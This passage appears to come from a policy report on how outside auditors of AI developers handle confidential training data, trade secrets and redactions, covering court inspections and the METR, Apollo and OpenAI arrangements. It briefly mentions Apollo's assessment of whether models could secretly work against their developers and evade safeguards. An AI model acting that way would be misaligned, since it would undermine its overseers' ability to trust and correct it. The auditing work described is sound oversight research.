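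Courts have not settled how trade-secret law treats such inference. The closest precedent may be *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a US appeals court considered a bot that had collected millions of insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could get a single quote for free, but the court held that taking so many could still be an improper way to acquire the underlying database. A developer could make the same argument about thousands of individually permitted queries.

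Confidentiality also has legal limits. The EU directive protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. US law protects those who report a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. A developer can't use an audit agreement to prevent such reports.

### Court-ordered inspection of training data

US copyright suits show how outsiders can examine a training set under strict controls. *The New York Times v. OpenAI* began in December 2023, and groups of authors have brought similar cases. To prove their claims, they need to search the training data for their own work, while OpenAI wants to keep the rest secret. The rules that OpenAI and a group of authors agreed in California in September 2024 are typical:

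1. OpenAI puts the data on a computer in a secure room at its offices, with no connection to the internet.
2. The other side's lawyers and experts accept a duty of confidentiality, show identification and sign a visitors' log.
3. They leave their telephones and cameras outside.
4. They may take notes but may not copy training data into them.

In the New York case, OpenAI also provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers' experts could run searches. The newspapers told the court that their team had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines in November 2024. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folders and file names, which made it unreliable as evidence. The newspapers did not allege that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspapers had requested.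 An auditor who works on a developer's machines runs the same risk, and should have an independent party keep a copy of the code and results.

The ban on copying would need to be wider in an AI audit, covering activations and gradients computed on the text as well as the text itself. An auditor who leaves with those files may be able to reconstruct the text, whereas a lawyer who notes that a folder contains 4,000 newspaper articles takes away very little of their text.

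In January 2026, a judge in the New York litigation upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search the conversations itself and produce only the relevant ones, but the judge held that US law did not require the least intrusive option. A similar offer from a developer would carry much more weight under the GDPR's necessity test.

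A court can punish a lawyer or expert who breaks its confidentiality order, exclude evidence, or impose costs. In a voluntary audit, the developer has to rely mainly on its contract with the auditor and, if the auditor misuses a secret, on a lawsuit after the damage is done.

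## How current audits handle confidential data

In a voluntary audit, the developer and the auditor negotiate the rules on confidential data and decide how much of them to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI announced unusually deep access for outside auditors in October and November 2026. Their published terms deal mostly with company secrets, and much less with the people whose data was used to train the models.

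### Anthropic and METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For the first review, METR (2025) worked from internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto their conclusions.

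The term "employee-like" doesn't by itself show whether METR's staff can download weights, compute gradients on training documents or read customers' conversations. A company may allow some employees to do these things and forbid others.

The evidence METR has used so far is a better guide to exposure. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. This work didn't require reading training records, such as a patient's letter, or gradients computed on them. The assessment therefore probably exposed very little training data, however much the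 team could have opened.

Anthropic says it uses the arrangement because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, including details of compute and training. The company shows this material to evaluators and relies on them to give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what they may receive, depending on the evaluation: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. One assessor is Transluce, a research nonprofit. The table gives the plans for the other three.

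| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Access that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Replies sampled from checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
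| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Apollo is sending six people for four months and will be given some of the training data, so it needs no attack to learn what that data contains. The choice of which documents count as relevant is what protects the rest.

METR will sample replies from the checkpoints, a form of access that Charnock and colleagues call black-box. It will also read transcripts from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. These transcripts are training material. The model wrote much of the text, but the tasks may include documents from elsewhere.

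Goodfire's work is the closest to white-box access. If monitoring a training run involves storing activations computed on private text, those activations could expose the text, as described earlier. OpenAI's short description does not specify whether Goodfire will use private or public text.

OpenAI's list includes weights only as checkpoints, and it doesn't distinguish between downloading a checkpoint and running it on OpenAI's servers. The list omits gradients and customers' conversations. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so the assessors should have little need for customers' messages. They are more likely to read conversations between the models and OpenAI's employees.

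Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from them, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what its staff learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a training set includes customers' emails, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo could not check it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes have no separate rule for personal data.

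Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. The narrower scope helps protect privacy, because an assessor with a defined question and a list of relevant files can reach fewer private records than one with an employee's general permissions.

### Government institutes

Much less is public about what government evaluators can see. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with the UK and US AI safety institutes. It also said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints and final release candidates of its o3 model. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests on early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. These statements do not establish whether the institutes could read activations and weights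 or only send prompts.

Anthropic has also worked with the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, on the safety and security of its models. The company mentioned this work in a December 2026 letter to Parliament but did not describe the institute's access. A government institute may have stronger physical security than a small nonprofit, but the public has even less information about how it handles training data.

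### How METR protects what it receives

METR has published more about its precautions than most auditors. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its replies, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR's computers run only approved programs, and software searches the logs for signs of unauthorized access. Staff training also covers less obvious leaks. For example, a calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room, and a researcher who confirms that METR has no access to one model reveals something about the others.

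These precautions are based on what developers want to keep secret. In its published classification, METR (2026) puts details of model designs, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in the most sensitive category. Unpublished replies from public models are two categories lower. A reply that contained a real patient's telephone number would therefore start in a low category if it came from a public model, although the harm to the patient would be the same whichever model produced it. METR calls the classification simplified, and its internal rules may cover such cases.

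METR has also disclosed two security incidents. In one, in March 2026, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a programming error disabled the login. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets a program use a model. The key gave access only to public models, but the attacker used it for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models so heavily.

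The second incident came closer to exposing private material. In May, METR accidentally let visitors to its public transcript viewer query a database, and a bug made unpublished evaluation results accessible. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive outputs by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the bug. Attackers had already probed that part of the system, though METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* likewise reported no evidence of access to sensitive information.

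Neither incident is known to have involved training data. The outputs in the database could have included memorized text, as any model's outputs can, but METR doesn't mention any. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an auditor exposing a developer's training data.

That record is only partly reassuring, because few auditors have employee-like access and they have had it for only a few months. If an auditor ran a membership test and kept the result private, the victim would not know to complain. The auditor's employer might not notice either. One organization that specializes in AI risk missed $600,000 of stolen computing for three weeks, so it could also miss a few hundred unusual queries.

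Developers have also begun to set conditions for auditors' systems. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic imposed security requirements on outside evaluators after incidents involving Claude in cybersecurity tests. Such requirements matter most when evaluators run tests on their own computers, which the developer doesn't monitor.

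### The evidence Anthropic removed

The first major dispute under these arrangements was over commercial secrets. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

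METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Outsiders can still examine part of the argument. According to Bot Mutiny, one benchmark index gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. The redactions matter because another analyst with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

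The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also disclosed less than the version METR received. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. That number was consistent with the public statement, but most readers would have imagined something lower.

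In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White refused to give the committee the full report or the missing passages, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. White did not cite anyone's privacy as a reason.

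After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR employee, wrote that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. These removals did not affect METR's conclusions. In March 2026, METR read the full version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and gave its opinion on whether the company's redactions were justified (METR, 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved what non-public information it could disclose.

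The heavier redactions in November may partly result from deeper access. Auditors who study compute budgets and internal forecasts base their conclusions on material that a competitor would want, while those who only question a model learn few secrets and can publish nearly everything.

### Who decides what the public sees

The companies offered auditors less freedom in negotiations than they had promised, according to people familiar with the talks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) contrasts the statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control" with both companies' attempts to gain significant control over publication. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch them work and barring anyone embedded at one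 laboratory from working at another at the same time.

Both measures could also protect training data, but each has a drawback. An observer might notice an auditor searching for a named patient, but would also learn what the auditor suspected about the company. A ban on working for two laboratories prevents an auditor from carrying facts between them, but if it applied to whole organizations as well as individuals, the supply of qualified auditors would quickly run out. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

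In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signatories include Stephen Casper and Florian Tramèr, whose work on audits and privacy attacks appears in earlier sections. The document calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions to protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. It would let companies redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

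This is more explicit about privacy than the terms OpenAI has announced, but the exception for third parties is hard to apply to a language model. A developer can remove a folder of customers' emails from an auditor's account, but it can't remove memorized emails from the model's weights in the same way, and an auditor with a privileged employee's access might be able to extract them. Read broadly, the exception could also defeat the audit. Authors, patients and website users produced much of a training set, so a company could call nearly all of it third-party data and refuse to show it.

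### Whether an employee's safeguards are enough

Developers already trust employees with training data under contracts and on monitored computers, so they can reasonably ask why auditors should need further safeguards. Six auditors only slightly increase the number of people who could steal a file. Using company equipment also removes the weakness behind METR's March incident, a private server that its security staff did not control.

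The comparison with employees works well for an assessment like METR's, which relied on interviews and company statistics, but less well when the auditor studies training documents or activations. Monitored computers make copying harder, but an auditor can extract a memorized letter or identify a training record without copying anything off the machine. Auditors also publish their results as part of their job, which most employees never do. Someone therefore has to check an audit report for combinations of figures that reveal a person's data, which a review for commercial secrets could easily miss.

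A patient whose letter is in a training set may object to an audit because they accepted that the developer's engineers could see the letter, but not that a series of outside organizations could. When an audit needs private records, the developer should add the technical limits described earlier, such as running approved code on its own servers and releasing only averages.

### Whether companies withhold too much

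Critics of the redactions have the stronger case about public evidence. Anthropic accepts that outsiders can't easily verify METR's work, and METR's agreement with a claim is weaker evidence for readers who can't see why it agreed. The withheld evidence can also be unwelcome. Of the two versions of the August risk report that Brinsa compares, only the private one included the possibility that the acceleration might exceed a factor of two.

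Anthropic's reason still deserves weight. METR had found that AI development was accelerating, and publishing methods that would help competitors could accelerate it further. But this concern applies much less to letting a parliamentary committee or a second evaluator read the full report in confidence. They could confirm that the evidence supports METR's conclusions without revealing the methods to competitors.

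Privacy does not justify the November redactions, because Anthropic gave only commercial and competitive reasons for them. It would justify removing a name or a medical detail, but seldom a growth rate or a compute budget. An agreement could treat personal and commercial information differently. The auditor could publish a compute figure after a year or two, since it loses its commercial value as models improve. A patient's diagnosis may stay sensitive for life, and the auditor rarely needs to publish it.
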